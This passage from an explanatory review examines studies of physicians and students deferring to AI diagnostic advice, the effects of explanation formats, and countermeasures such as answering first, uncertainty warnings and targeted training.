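Comparing groups on the same task avoids part of this problem. The researchers also tested 320 medical students, and counted anyone who was right only in cases where the AI was right as "deferential". The deferential share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But someone who ignored the AI and didn't know the answers to the two or three cases it got wrong would also count as deferential. The measure therefore mixes deference with lack of knowledge, which is more common among students.

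#### Checking an explanation or learning from it

Xu proposes that experts compare an explanation with what they already know. Xu says in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that for a less experienced reader, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

Suppose the asthma system recommends adenosine because its record reader left out the patient's asthma, and explains that the guideline supports the drug. An experienced emergency doctor knows that adenosine can tighten the airways, so they may ask about asthma before giving it and catch the omission without opening the trace. A new doctor who has just learned from the explanation that adenosine is the usual treatment has no reason to ask.

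The physicians' results give this account some support. With written explanations, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), and this benefit held even when the AI was wrong. They may have used the text to judge the answer, but nobody observed how they read it. Experienced doctors could also resist advice because they are more sure of themselves.

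Chanda and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this protection. Of their 43 physicians who had finished specialist training, 33 had at least four years of experience since then, yet the group as a whole often gave up right answers when a passage seemed to contradict them. Perhaps experts can dismiss a model's own reasoning more easily than a textbook extract, because a textbook is the kind of source they would normally check against. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether this is the reason.

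*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. An expert who lacks the patient's notes, or the time to read them, may be little more able than a novice to check its advice.

Doctors' expertise could also decline as they use AI. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors who had routinely used AI during colonoscopies went back to working without it. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, long use of these systems could weaken the knowledge doctors need to catch the systems' errors.

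### Reasoning steps and lists of alternatives

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared ways of presenting AI diagnoses to 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw a different form of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

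| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnosis followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically clear.

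Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone. The advantage over the diagnosis alone came partly from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. It may also have come from radiologists following right advice more often, in 91% to 94% of cases with the reasoning and 81% to 90% without it.

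The result for the list suggests that displaying alternatives may not make doctors more sceptical. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a doctor may take five named options to be complete and stop looking for a sixth. The comparison is rough because the three formats were wrong on different numbers of cases (five, seven and four of the 20), and because a radiologist who independently reached the same wrong diagnosis would also count as following the advice.

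The list is also an imperfect substitute for the dissent of a medical panel, because a single model ranked the options without presenting any of them as an objection to the first. A message such as "The drug checker opposes adenosine because of her asthma" gives a doctor something specific to look up. Testing whether such a message works better than a list would require a separate trial.

Contradictory findings like these are common. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of the 53, 38 reported that these improved interpretability and diagnostic accuracy, and 22 reported that some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance. The two numbers add up to 60, so at least seven studies reported both. These counts don't show which effect is larger, and the review didn't pool the results because the tasks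 and measures differed too much.

In one study from the same review, which varied whether the recommendations were right, explanations helped clinicians agree with right recommendations and reject wrong ones. But few studies measure this. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, only six used a measure of calibration, while 41 relied on clinicians' self-reports.

### Countermeasures and their costs

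#### Recording one's own answer first

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In their experiment, half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four physicians. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy for physicians or lay people.

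Answering before seeing the advice isn't enough by itself to make clinicians reject wrong advice. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up correct answers. Answering first may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on earlier diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards.

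#### Warnings about uncertainty

A warning should ideally appear only when the advice is doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six contained deliberate errors, as in their earlier trial. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a score, which was the average rating from three language models of different families.

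Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence here for a countermeasure, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random and measured performance instead of trust. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, and the overall score doesn't show whether physicians also rejected more of the good advice.

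The planted errors probably made the traffic light look more useful than it would be in a hospital. The researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three rating models had no particular tendency to make the same mistakes. Models' natural errors overlap much more. Kohli found that nine models' votes were worth only about two independent votes. If the three models rated the adenosine recommendation from a summary that omitted the asthma, all of them might rate it green.

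Showing a model's confidence offers less protection against wrong advice. In Xu and colleagues' study, wrong advice lowered lay participants' accuracy by 14.6 points when it was shown with only the model's confidence.

#### Training and prompts to verify

All 44 physicians in the first ChatGPT trial had taken the 20-hour course, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies with targeted training in a particular tool and its explanations, which reported better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, especially among novices. Training in the faults of one system may be more useful than general advice to be critical.

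Chanda and colleagues' procedure prompted physicians to verify CORA's answer by requiring them to judge every cited passage before continuing. They had to judge whether each passage supported the answer, which is different from checking whether the answer was right or whether anything in the case contradicted it. For the patient with the fast heart rhythm, a more useful prompt would be "Does she have any condition that rules out adenosine?", but the developers would have to know in advance which question to ask.

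#### Time spent and good advice rejected

Checking advice takes time, but the trials provide little evidence of how much. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone, so doctors had three times as much to read. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes the "hidden work" of verifying outputs, settling disagreements and dealing with false alarms, which can use up the time a system saves.

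The other problem is that doctors reject good advice. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so making the physicians who had access to it more sceptical would have been the wrong remedy.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, a countermeasure that made physicians ignore CORA completely would have prevented the 17 errors that followed wrong advice, but also all 110 corrections. If a countermeasure prevented all 17 errors but also more than 17 of the corrections (about 15%), and changed nothing else, the physicians would give more wrong answers than without it. A hospital could accept losing more corrections if following wrong advice was more dangerous than leaving an error uncorrected.
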